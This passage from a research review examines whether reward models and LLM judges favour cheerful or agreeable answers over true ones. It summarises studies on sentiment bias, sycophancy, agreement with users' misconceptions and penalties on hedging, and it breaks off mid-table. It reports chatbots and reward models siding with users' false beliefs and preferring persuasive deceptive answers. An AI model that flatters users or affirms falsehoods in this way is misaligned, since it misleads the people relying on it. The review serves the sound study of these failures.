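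Positive sentiment was among the features that raised the score most, along with harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and respect for privacy. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81, on scores that ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The reward model was an early one from the open-source project OpenAssistant, with only 435 million parameters, so these values may not carry over to current models.

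Training on HH-RLHF changed the coefficients considerably. In an earlier version of the model, trained only on other datasets, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 and eloquence raised it by 1.40. The traits that a reward model favors can evidently depend a lot on which comparisons its developers chose.

A regression can control only for labelled features, and two answers to the same prompt may differ in many others. The sentiment label also doesn't distinguish a warm answer from one that reports something pleasant. Revel and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using a small language model, Mistral 7B, to rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while aiming to preserve their meaning. They checked the meaning with a text-similarity model and analysed only texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same.

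Before the rewriting, the reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs. On the rewritten pairs it agreed on 71%. The researchers looked at changes in five features, and only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the answer that people had chosen became less positive, the odds that the model would switch to the wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.13. When the rejected answer became more positive, they rose by a factor of 1.12. (The paper's sentence about the second figure refers to the chosen answer, but the symbol in its formula is the one for the rejected answer, which also makes more sense.)

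These effects are small. If 10% of pairs would have switched anyway, a factor of 1.13 raises that to about 11%. But the effects are in the direction expected from a preference for positive wording, and the rewrites were meant to keep the meaning fixed. The similarity check is a weak safeguard, because similarity models often rate "the café will make money" and "the café will lose money" as close in meaning when they share a topic and most of their words.

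### Emotional wording on the worse answer

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, controls for quality more strictly. It starts with pairs from a dataset in which people have already chosen the better answer. For the sentiment test, Gemini 2.0 Flash was told to remove emotional wording from the better answer and add it to the worse one, keeping the content of both otherwise the same. The resulting pairs resemble the earlier decimals example, in which the true answer begins "Regrettably, 0.9 is greater than 0.11" and the false one is "wonderful and exciting".

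A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the two rewritten answers, and the researchers kept a pair only if the originally better answer was still judged better. Of 500 sentiment pairs, 397 passed. Two human annotators checked 12 of these and found that, in every pair, the tone had changed but the order of quality had not. That is reassuring, but 12 is a small sample.

The benchmark measures how often the new wording turns a right verdict into a wrong one:

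$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the rewrite and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the rewrite}}$$

The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) excludes pairs that the judge got wrong from the start, because those errors may reflect ignorance instead of bias. A reward model's verdict is whichever answer it scores higher.

| Kind of judge | Number tested | Lowest sentiment rate | Highest | Average |
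|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 7 | 4.7% | 14.9% | 10% |
| LLM judges working from a prompt | 7 | 3.0% | 22.3% | 10% |
| LLM judges fine-tuned for judging | 4 | 20.6% | 51.4% | 32% |

In the worst reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the rewrites reversed about 15% of correct verdicts (45 of some 300). Skywork's two newer models had the lowest rates, 4.7% and 6.5%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to more and cleaner preference data. Of the nine biases the researchers tested in reward models, only fake citations and appeals to authority had less effect than sentiment. Attractive formatting reversed 36% of correct verdicts on average, and extra length reversed 25%.

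Even the low rates may overstate the effect of tone, because any rewrite changes other things. Across all nine biases, the changes turned 288 of one newer Skywork model's right verdicts wrong, but they also turned 243 wrong verdicts right. That is nearly half of its roughly 510 original wrong verdicts, corrected by changes that should have favored the worse answer. Part of the reason is probably the filter, which kept only pairs where Gemini 2.5 Pro still judged the better answer to be better. But some of the 288 reversals from right to wrong must also be accidents of rewriting. A control in which Gemini rewrote the answers without adding emotion would help separate the effect of emotional wording from these accidents, much as RATE's second rewrite does.

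### Emotional wording on the better answer

JudgeBiasBench adds emotional wording only to the worse answer, so it can detect a judge's bias toward such wording but not a bias against it. A judge with a strong bias against emotional wording would choose the worse answer even less often and would look robust. CALM, an earlier benchmark for LLM judges, added emotional wording to each answer in turn and found that the bias was mostly against it.

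Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built CALM's sentiment test from mathematics and science questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two correct answers to each question, one clearer than the other, then rewrote one answer at a time in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, compared the answers before and after the rewrites.

The judges repeated their verdict at least 97% of the time when they saw the same unmodified pair twice, but only 65% to 80% of the time after an emotional rewrite. Adding emotion to the better answer generally made them less accurate, while adding it to the worse answer made them more accurate. Cheerfulness did the least damage and fear the most. The judges therefore seem to have preferred plain text to cheerful text, and cheerful text to unhappy text. A simple preference for positive wording would have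 led them to favor the cheerful answers over the plain ones.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) reran CALM's tests on five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and on two judges from CALM's original group. It also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. It did not test reward models, although the sentiment test would work on them because it only changes an answer's wording.

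They made two changes that affect the sentiment results. CALM's released data always showed the better answer first, so a judge that simply preferred the first answer would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues put the better answer first only half the time. They also subtracted the judge's own inconsistency. If $\text{CR}$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same when a judge sees an identical prompt again, and $\text{RR}$ is the share that stay the same after the rewrite, then the excess

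$$E = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

is the share of verdicts that changed because of the rewrite. By this measure, newer LLM judges had almost stopped favouring answers for their position, but their reaction to emotional tone had not weakened since 2024. All eight typed decision models reacted to tone more than to any other cue in the study. When the emotional wording was on the better answer, the accuracy of a typical one fell from 99% to 42%.

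That fall is less alarming than it sounds because both answers in each pair are correct, so the judges were not choosing false answers over true ones. In one pair, the worse answer correctly works out the price of a pen but ends "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude". A judge could reasonably prefer this to a fearful or furious explanation of the same sum. The prompt told judges to consider helpfulness and to ignore the order and length of the answers, but it did not tell them to ignore tone.

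Lukassen and colleagues also found signs that the rewrites changed more than tone. Some rewrites changed the verdict of almost every LLM judge and others changed almost none, and the choice of prompt accounted for 90% of the variation. If the judges had simply differed in how much they disliked emotion, the choice of judge should have mattered more. The rewrites most likely changed clarity too, since an explanation full of dread may be harder to follow, and clarity is what separates the better answer from the worse one in these pairs.

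On roughly a fifth of the prompts, a typical typed decision model kept its verdict after an emotional rewrite but changed its probability by more than 0.10. Counting reversed verdicts misses these shifts, but they would still affect reinforcement learning, because the policy learns from the size of the score as well as from which answer ranks first.

### Tone, content or both

The studies disagree partly because their rewrites change different things.

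| Study | What it tested | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | reward models | sentiment, often including the claim itself | tone and content together |
| Revel and colleagues, regression | one small reward model | nothing; it compares existing answers | an association with tone and content together |
| Revel and colleagues, rewrites | the same reward model | tone, with a weak check on meaning | mostly tone |
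| Zhou and colleagues | reward models and LLM judges | emotion added to the worse answer and removed from the better one | tone, but only a liking for it |
| Ye and colleagues; Lukassen and colleagues | LLM judges; the rerun adds typed decision models | emotion on either answer, both of them correct | tone, mixed with clarity |

The rewrites by Revel and colleagues and the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues come closest to isolating tone in reward models, and both found modest effects. The largest effects of tone came from judges that compare two answers side by side, and those judges favored answers without emotional wording of any kind. These studies don't show whether reward models do the same, because none of them put emotional wording on the better answer and scored it with a reward model.

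None of the designs holds the tone fixed while making the facts better or worse. A reward model could pass every test of tone in the table and still score a kindly worded promise of profit higher than an equally kind report of the café's loss. Measuring the valence bias $b$ therefore requires designs that vary the facts.

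## Agreement with the user and how it differs from a preference for good news

Either sycophancy or a preference for good news could explain most examples of chatbots flattering people, because users usually hope for good news. The two lead to different answers when, for example, a café owner wrongly believes that her healthy business will fail. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with her, while one biased towards good news would tend to tell her that the business will survive.

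### The wrongly pessimistic user

The toy score can cover the gloomy café owner with one more term:

$$r = a \cdot c + b \cdot v + s \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is +1 for an answer that agrees with the user and −1 for one that contradicts her, and the weight $s$ measures how much the score favours agreement. For a hopeful user whose café will lose money, the true answer is unpleasant and contradicts her, so its score exceeds the false answer's by $a - 2b - 2s$. For the gloomy user, the true answer also contradicts her but is pleasant, so the difference is $a + 2b - 2s$.

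With $a$ fixed at 1.5, three imaginary reward models give the true answer these chances of winning:

| Weights | Hopeful user, café will lose money | Gloomy user, café will make money |
|---|---|---|
| valence only (b = 1, s = 0) | 38% | 97% |
| agreement only (b = 0, s = 1) | 38% | 38% |
| some of each (b = 0.5, s = 0.5) | 38% | 82% |

The hopeful user's case doesn't distinguish the three, because it depends only on the sum of $b$ and $s$. The difference between the two leads is $4b$, so an experimenter also needs the gloomy user to measure the valence bias. This assumes that agreement counts equally in both cases, but it may not, since someone who expects the worst might be glad to hear they are wrong.

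*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, describes a user who is sure that something is wrong even though five doctors have pronounced them healthy. One reply calls the user an expert on their own body and recommends finding a doctor who will listen. Another points out that five doctors agree and that anxiety can cause real physical symptoms. The researchers consider both replies acceptable but the second better. A reward model that favours agreement should score the first higher. One that favours good news should lean towards the second, although the mention of anxiety means that it isn't purely good news.

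### Liking and disliking the same text

The best-known test of sycophancy towards both positive and negative opinions comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five AI assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems. The user either gave no opinion or added a statement such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". GPT-4 then judged whether each comment written after an opinion was more positive than the one written without.

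The assistants were more positive about texts the user liked and more negative about texts the user disliked. A general preference for pleasant content would have made their comments favourable whatever the user thought. In one example, agreeing with the user led Claude 2 to give an answer that was both false and more negative. The text correctly explained that the sun looks white from space because its light mixes all the visible colours. Claude 2 called this argument strong and accurate when the user liked it, but when the user disliked it, Claude 2 replied that it "rests on a flawed premise" and denied that sunlight contains such a mix.

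The assistants' harsh comments on texts the user disliked are good evidence that sycophancy isn't just cheerfulness, but this evidence concerns assistants, not the reward models behind them. The comments also weren't bad news for the user, who already disliked the text. The assistants were also more positive when the user claimed to have written the text, where agreement and good news again coincide.

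Testing both sides of a question also helps separate agreement with the user from a model's own opinions. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) had users take each side in turn. On whether cats or dogs are better, the language model agreed with one side in 100% of trials and the other in 95%. On remote work, the rates were 100% and only 10%. Testing only the first side would have suggested perfect sycophancy, but the agreement mostly reflected the model's own leaning. On the shape of the Earth, the rates were 0% and 100%.

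In ordinary use, agreement, tone and good news are often hard to separate. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that language models soften or withhold negative judgements of people's conduct when they reply to the person directly, compared with when they assess the same conduct independently. Telling someone that they behaved badly is both disagreement and bad news, so the finding could reflect a preference for agreement or for good news. Tone can affect agreement too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained language models to write more warmly and then tested them on factual questions. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' when the questions were asked plainly, and 11 points higher when the user also stated a false belief. Most of the increase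 was therefore a general loss of accuracy, but about 4 of the 11 points came from the user's false belief.

### False beliefs and persuasive answers

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each test, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

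The reward model scored three kinds of answer. The plain truthful answer was a curt denial such as "I don't think that's right." The helpful truthful answer was a paragraph explaining why the user was mistaken. The sycophantic answer was a persuasive paragraph defending the misconception, written by a model instructed to deceive people subtly. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest.

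The sycophantic answer beat the plain denial for 95% of the misconceptions, but it usually lost to the helpful truthful answer. The researchers had sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, according to how likely Claude 2 thought each was to be true. At the hardest level, the sycophantic answer still beat the helpful truthful one 45% of the time.

The comparisons behind the 95% and 45% figures differ in more than how gently the user is corrected, so the fall between them doesn't measure the benefit of gentleness. The helpful answer gives reasons, unlike the plain denial. The 95% also covers all the misconceptions, while the 45% covers only the hardest. The researchers picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates for its high score, whereas the plain denial was the highest-scoring of only three stock phrases, and they describe no such selection for the helpful answer.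 The 95% therefore shows mainly that a one-line denial scores badly against the best of several thousand persuasive essays. The 45% is more worrying because both answers are full paragraphs, though it comes from only about 33 misconceptions.

These figures provide little evidence about whether reward models prefer good news. The misconceptions include hopeful ones ("celery juice can cure autoimmune disorders"), gloomy ones ("vaccines are dangerous") and many that are neither ("all rivers flow north to south"). Agreeing with the user therefore meant affirming good news in some cases and bad news in others, and Sharma and colleagues did not report the results separately. Separate results would be an easy way to look for a valence bias. If the sycophantic answer won more often for hopeful errors than for gloomy ones of the same difficulty, that would suggest such a bias.

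The experiment may not measure agreement with the user, because it didn't include a user with no opinion for comparison. The hardest level includes beliefs that many well-informed people hold, such as that learning music improves your thinking, and the researchers warn that a few of the misconceptions may be true. If the reward model couldn't identify the correct paragraph, it might have scored the persuasive false one just as highly for a user with no opinion.

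For each misconception, five crowdworkers compared the helpful truthful answer with the sycophantic one, without looking anything up. They tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters hadn't stated these beliefs themselves, so a wish for agreement doesn't easily explain their mistakes either. More likely, a well-written false argument sometimes convinced them.

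Whatever the cause, a reward model that scores such arguments highly is bad at filtering them out. The researchers also had the Claude 2 reward model choose among 4,096 answers from the deceptive model, some of which refuted the misconception despite the instructions. It chose a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the misconceptions at the hardest level. A selector that always chose a truthful answer when one was available would have chosen a sycophantic answer for about 25%.

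### Wrong suggestions and hedged answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for newer reward models. They tested four strong recent models and an older, much weaker one based on the DeBERTa language model. For each model, they kept only the multiple-choice questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. They then added "I think the answer is" to each question, followed by either the right answer or a wrong one.

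| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | over 99% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best of these favored the user's wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Some of this is probably instability rather than agreement, because Skywork's Llama model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 11% of the time even when the user suggested the correct one.

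All five reward models favoured users' wrong answers more often on school mathematics than on PlausibleQA, a set of general questions with tempting wrong options. For Skywork's Llama model, the rates were 51% and 12%. The mathematics answers contained no working, so the model had to work out the result itself, and some of its original right answers may have been lucky guesses. The higher rate on mathematics fits the toy score, in which agreement matters more when correctness sensitivity is low. It is also discouraging for the café owner, whose question is school mathematics.

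Nearly all these questions are about neutral facts, so the study measures agreement ($s$) and tells us almost nothing about valence ($b$).

A user's opinion can be evidence, so siding with the user isn't always a fault. On questions that the AllenAI model had got wrong, a correct suggestion moved it to the right answer in 70% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. Skywork's Llama model, which followed wrong users much less, moved to the right answer in 27% to 50% of cases. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) develops this idea for language models. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. A habit of giving too much weight to any claim in the prompt explains that result, while a wish to please the user doesn't.

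Fein and colleagues also found that reward models have a strong bias towards confident answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a right answer and compared it with a blunt wrong one. The hedge reduced the models' accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. On school mathematics, the models scored the hedged right answer above the blunt wrong one in only 25% to 47% of cases. This reverses the order in the OpenAI guidelines described earlier, which rank a hedged right answer above any wrong one.

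The penalty on hedging also contrasts with the one-word tests, in which noncommittal replies such as "disputed" scored well, probably because those questions, unlike these, had no agreed answer. The penalty could lower the scores of replies that give honest bad news, because warnings about the future usually involve some uncertainty. A reply such as "I can't be sure, but on these figures the café will probably run out of money" could lose points for contradicting a hopeful user, for bringing bad news and for hedging.

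### How often was the user right?

Sycophancy is usually blamed on human raters. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), raters may prefer answers that affirm their views, and the reward model learns to score such answers higher. There is evidence that people like these answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

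Sharma and colleagues looked for the same preference in 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. The regression included optimism as a separate feature, so a preference for cheerful answers can't fully explain the effect of agreement, at least to the extent that GPT-4 could tell the two apart.

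None of this shows that raters reward *unwarranted* agreement. If a user correctly believes that the Earth orbits the Sun, the better answer will usually agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore built a grader in which a language model first labels the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other categories, then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The grader flags an answer when it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

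Three of the authors checked the grader on 299 answers, and it matched their majority verdict on 92%. All 24 mistakes were false alarms, so the grader overstates how common unwarranted agreement is.

The researchers also used the grader on chatbots. They wrote SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages in which invented users make false, contested or unverifiable claims. Some of these users invite criticism and others plainly don't want it. On average, fourteen language models wrongly agreed with 14% of the messages from the users most open to criticism and 34% of those from the least open. This is sycophancy in the ordinary sense, since the models wrongly agreed most often with the users who least wanted to be corrected. The researchers then used preference data to check whether raters reward the same behaviour.

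They graded about 42,000 examples from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare two chatbots and vote. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

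| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, where the margin reached 23.4 points for invalid moral claims, such as a one-sided view of a quarrel that a good answer would question. Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two differ partly because Arena voters pick whichever answer they personally like, while Community Alignment asks people to think about values.

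The figures for particular kinds of claim are less certain than the totals because each may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, in which case the margin of error could be as large as 15 points. Two other graders also found positive overall margins in all three datasets, but any two of the three graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer in a pair was more agreeable.

Raters also seem to dislike being corrected when they are right. In Chatbot Arena, where voters choose between two answers, only the rejected answer wrongly challenged the user in 6.3% of cases, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2%. Only the preferred answer wrongly agreed with the user in 10.9% of cases, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. Judging by these gaps, voters' dislike of wrong challenges was about twice as strong as their preference for wrong agreement.

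This is reassuring about the raters but less so about the reward models, because warranted agreement can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose that raters care only about the truth and choose the right answer 82% of the time, which corresponds to $a = 1.5$ in the toy score. Suppose also that 80% of users' claims are right, and that the reward model can't tell which. The agreeing answer then wins with probability

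$$0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.69$$

In the best-fitting scores, an answer that agrees with the user scores higher than one that disagrees by $\ln(0.69/0.31)$, or about 0.8. The reward model has learned what *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* calls an "agreement is good" heuristic, although no rater wanted to be flattered. When the user is wrong, the false answer scores higher by the same amount, and the true one has only a 31% chance of being preferred.

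A reward model that could check every claim would not need this shortcut, so the effect should be strongest on difficult questions. The results on school mathematics are consistent with that. Fein and colleagues also found that agreement is hard to separate from quality inside a reward model. On mathematics questions that the AllenAI model had got wrong, it followed a correct suggestion 96% of the time. When they removed the internal signal that best distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, that rate fell to 28%.

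Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility of such a shortcut but did not test for it, because they did not train a reward model on any of the three datasets. Their one training experiment used LLM judges with written rubrics. A direct test would train two reward models on the same number of comparisons, one on data where users are mostly right and the other on data where they are right half the time, and then compare how the two models score responses that agree with a false claim.

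The same arithmetic applies to good news. Most moles that people worry about are harmless, so a reward model that can't tell from a description whether a mole is harmless could learn from honest raters that the reassuring answer is usually better. It would then have a preference for good news that no rater shared, and would tend to underrate the correct answer for the few people whose moles are cancerous.

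## How human ratings and safety labels favour pleasant answers

In the example of the moles, the raters cared only about the truth. Real people also react to how unpleasant the news is, and their reactions can affect the labels used to train a reward model. The evidence for this comes mostly from psychology and from studies of how people label data, and none of it directly measures whether raters favour pleasant AI answers.

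### Disliking the messenger

People tend to dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messenger plainly had nothing to do with it. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on this. In the first, participants could win $2 if a research assistant drew the right kind of number, odd or even, from a hat. A second assistant read the number out. Participants who lost rated the second assistant less likeable than the winners did.

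In one experiment in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019), participants imagined learning whether a skin biopsy showed cancer. Bad news made them dislike the nurse who delivered the result but not the nurse who was there to book a follow-up. Another experiment found that this effect differs from people's dislike of information they disagree with, which suggests that people can react against bad news for reasons other than wanting agreement.

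In one experiment, participants also judged the bearer of bad news to be less competent. This may matter more than likeability for preference data, since a rater who doubts the competence of an answer's source may conclude that the answer is wrong. John and colleagues' lottery players knew the news was true, but a rater comparing the loss and profit answers about the café has to decide which to believe, so dislike can more easily affect the choice.

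People disliked the messenger more when bad news was unexpected, as news of a loss would be to a hopeful café owner. They disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well. According to the Everyday Psych blog post *The Bearer of Bad News*, an apology or a show of empathy was not enough. If the same holds for chatbots, a kindly worded answer about a loss could still be at a disadvantage.

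People are also reluctant to pass on bad news. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, their experiment aimed to rule out other reasons for silence, such as an expected punishment. In a later version, reported in *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017), students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed, a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for 53% of the variation in reluctance, but only 11% of the variation in how likely they said they were to tell the friend.

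These were imagined scenarios, but a field test found a similar pattern. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more of the cards with good news for the recipient, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid.

Neither the messenger experiments nor the research on the MUM effect involved people who rate AI answers, and the two effects probably apply to different raters. A paid rater loses nothing if the café fails, so dislike of the messenger should mainly affect users who rate answers to their own questions, for example with a thumbs-down. Reluctance to pass on bad news could affect paid raters too. Dibble's students also had nothing at stake, and their reluctance was mostly associated with a fear of distressing the friend. A rater who imagines the café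 owner reading the answer might feel the same way and choose the answer they would be more comfortable giving her.

### Missing errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how people rate AI answers, varying how confident the answers sounded but not how good the news in them was. In their first experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

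Raters may give factual errors little weight partly because they don't notice them. In a second experiment, the researchers told language models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers looked for errors, and the researchers also checked a sample of the answers. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

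| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| none | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers' percentages are rough, since each probably rests on 60 answers or fewer, and the researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. Even so, the gap between the two groups is large. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker would have spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

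When raters miss errors, even a mild liking for good news can decide the label. Suppose that raters who notice the mistake in the answer about the café's profit always reject that answer, and that the rest choose it 60% of the time because it is more pleasant. Dividing the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers' suggests that roughly 57% of raters would notice the mistake in a cautious answer and 9% in an assertive one. The true answer would then win 74% of comparisons with a cautious falsehood but only 45% with an assertive one, although the raters' taste for good news is the same in both cases.

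A rater's dislike of an answer can also affect their judgement of its facts. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. Although these answers were no less true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, the crowdworkers marked them as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it affect their other judgements. If a gloomy answer makes a poor first impression, valence could affect the labels even when developers ask only about accuracy.

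Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This fits the penalty on hedged answers that Fein and colleagues found in reward models. Some of the effect may come from pleasantness, because the instructions to the models also changed the sentiment of their answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of assertiveness from that of sentiment.

### One label for several judgements

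The wording of a question can also change a label. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked crowdworkers about photographs of clothes, meals and dogs, and about online comments. One group answered factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. Another group read a rule against three such features and said whether each item broke it. There were 2,000 items of each kind, and twenty people from each group labelled every item. An item broke the rule if it had any of the three features, so in principle the two groups should have agreed.

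The factual answers implied more violations in every setting. The difference averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. People in the second group also reported seeing 11 of the 12 features less often than the first group did. Being asked for a verdict seems to have changed which features people were willing to report. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave borderline items the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone, whereas a wrong description would only be inaccurate.

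A rater who has to say which of two chatbot answers is better faces a similar mixture of questions, although nobody in this study made such a comparison. One rater may consider which answer is true, and another which one they would rather receive. Suppose that half the raters of the café answers consider which is true and choose the loss answer 90% of the time, while the other half consider which they would rather receive and choose it 20% of the time. The loss answer then wins 55% of comparisons, and the best-fitting scores put it ahead by $\ln(55/45)$, or 0.2. If every rater had considered which answer was true, its lead would have been $\ln(90/10)$, or 2.2.

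Instructions can lead raters to answer the second question. Hosking and colleagues asked their quality raters to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves, and then, "how happy would you be with the response?" A rater who took this literally would give the loss answer a low rating, since nobody is happy to learn that their café will fail. The researchers also found that overall scores followed almost every kind of error more closely when raters had first checked the answer for specific errors. So the label depends partly on what the rater was thinking about beforehand.

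### Grim subjects and rejected answers

Safety labels could bias a reward model against unpleasant content even if raters judge every pair correctly. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour. One answer names a poison and a lethal dose, the other declines to help, and raters rightly choose the refusal. The developers want the model to learn that helping to kill someone is bad, but it could also fit this label by lowering the score of any answer that describes poison and death.

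In a hypothetical set of 100 such pairs, 60 have only the rejected answer describing something grim, 10 have only the chosen answer doing so, and 30 have both or neither. If grimness were the only feature a Bradley–Terry model used, it would subtract $\ln(60/10)$, or about 1.8 points, from the score of every grim answer, including an accurate one telling a patient that a tumour has spread.

A real reward model can use much more information than this and may learn to recognise harm itself. For that, it needs pairs in which the grimmer answer isn't the more harmful one, such as the 10 in which the grimmer answer won. When someone writes about suicidal feelings, for example, raters might prefer an answer that discusses suicide frankly to one that cheerfully changes the subject. Refusals also help because they often mention the grim subject, so it appears in the chosen answer too. The risk is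 therefore greatest when the safety data contains mostly short, bland refusals and few frank answers on painful subjects.

The evidence that reward models take this shortcut is indirect. The shortcut could explain the low scores for the names of groups of people, though Christian and colleagues suspected that these scores were a side effect of safety training. Hosking and colleagues couldn't test how harmfulness affects ratings because fewer than 1% of their texts were harmful.

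Balagopalan and colleagues' work on online comments is a closer comparison, although they trained text classifiers, not reward models. Classifiers trained on factual labels, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, found more rule violations than people did when they judged the rule directly. Similarly, a developer who collects safety labels by asking whether an answer mentions violence might get a harsher model than one who asks whether the answer does harm. However, the labels from people who answered factual questions and people who judged the rule differed significantly for only 3.5% of individual comments, compared with 38% of meals.

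### Weighing truth against kindness

People who give feedback to each other face the same conflict between truth and pleasantness. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model a speaker who has to comment on, say, a friend's poem. The speaker wants to inform the friend, to be kind, and to come across as someone who cares about both. The value of an utterance $w$ to the speaker is

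$$U(w) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P(s \mid w) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}[V(s) \mid w] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P(\phi \mid w) - C(w)$$

Here $s$ is the true quality of the poem, from zero to three hearts, and the probabilities describe what the listener believes after hearing $w$. The first term is higher when the listener gives more credence to the true quality. The second is the number of hearts the listener expects the poem to deserve. In the third, $\phi$ is the balance the speaker wants to appear to strike, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty, and the term is higher when the listener attributes that balance to the speaker. The weights $\omega$ set the importance of each goal, and $C(w)$ is a small penalty for longer utterances. The speaker chooses an utterance with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha U(w)}$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the speaker more likely to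 choose the utterance with the highest $U(w)$.

The first two terms resemble correctness and valence in the toy score. The kindness term does not depend on whether the statement is true, since a false "amazing" gives the listener as high an opinion of the poem as a true one.

The third term explains why people are often indirect. The example below uses a poem that deserves zero hearts. The values of the three terms are invented, but the weights (0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for appearance) are those Yoon and colleagues estimated for people trying to be both informative and kind. The totals leave out the penalty for length.

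| Utterance | Informing | Kindness | Appearance | Total without appearance | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | −0.1 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
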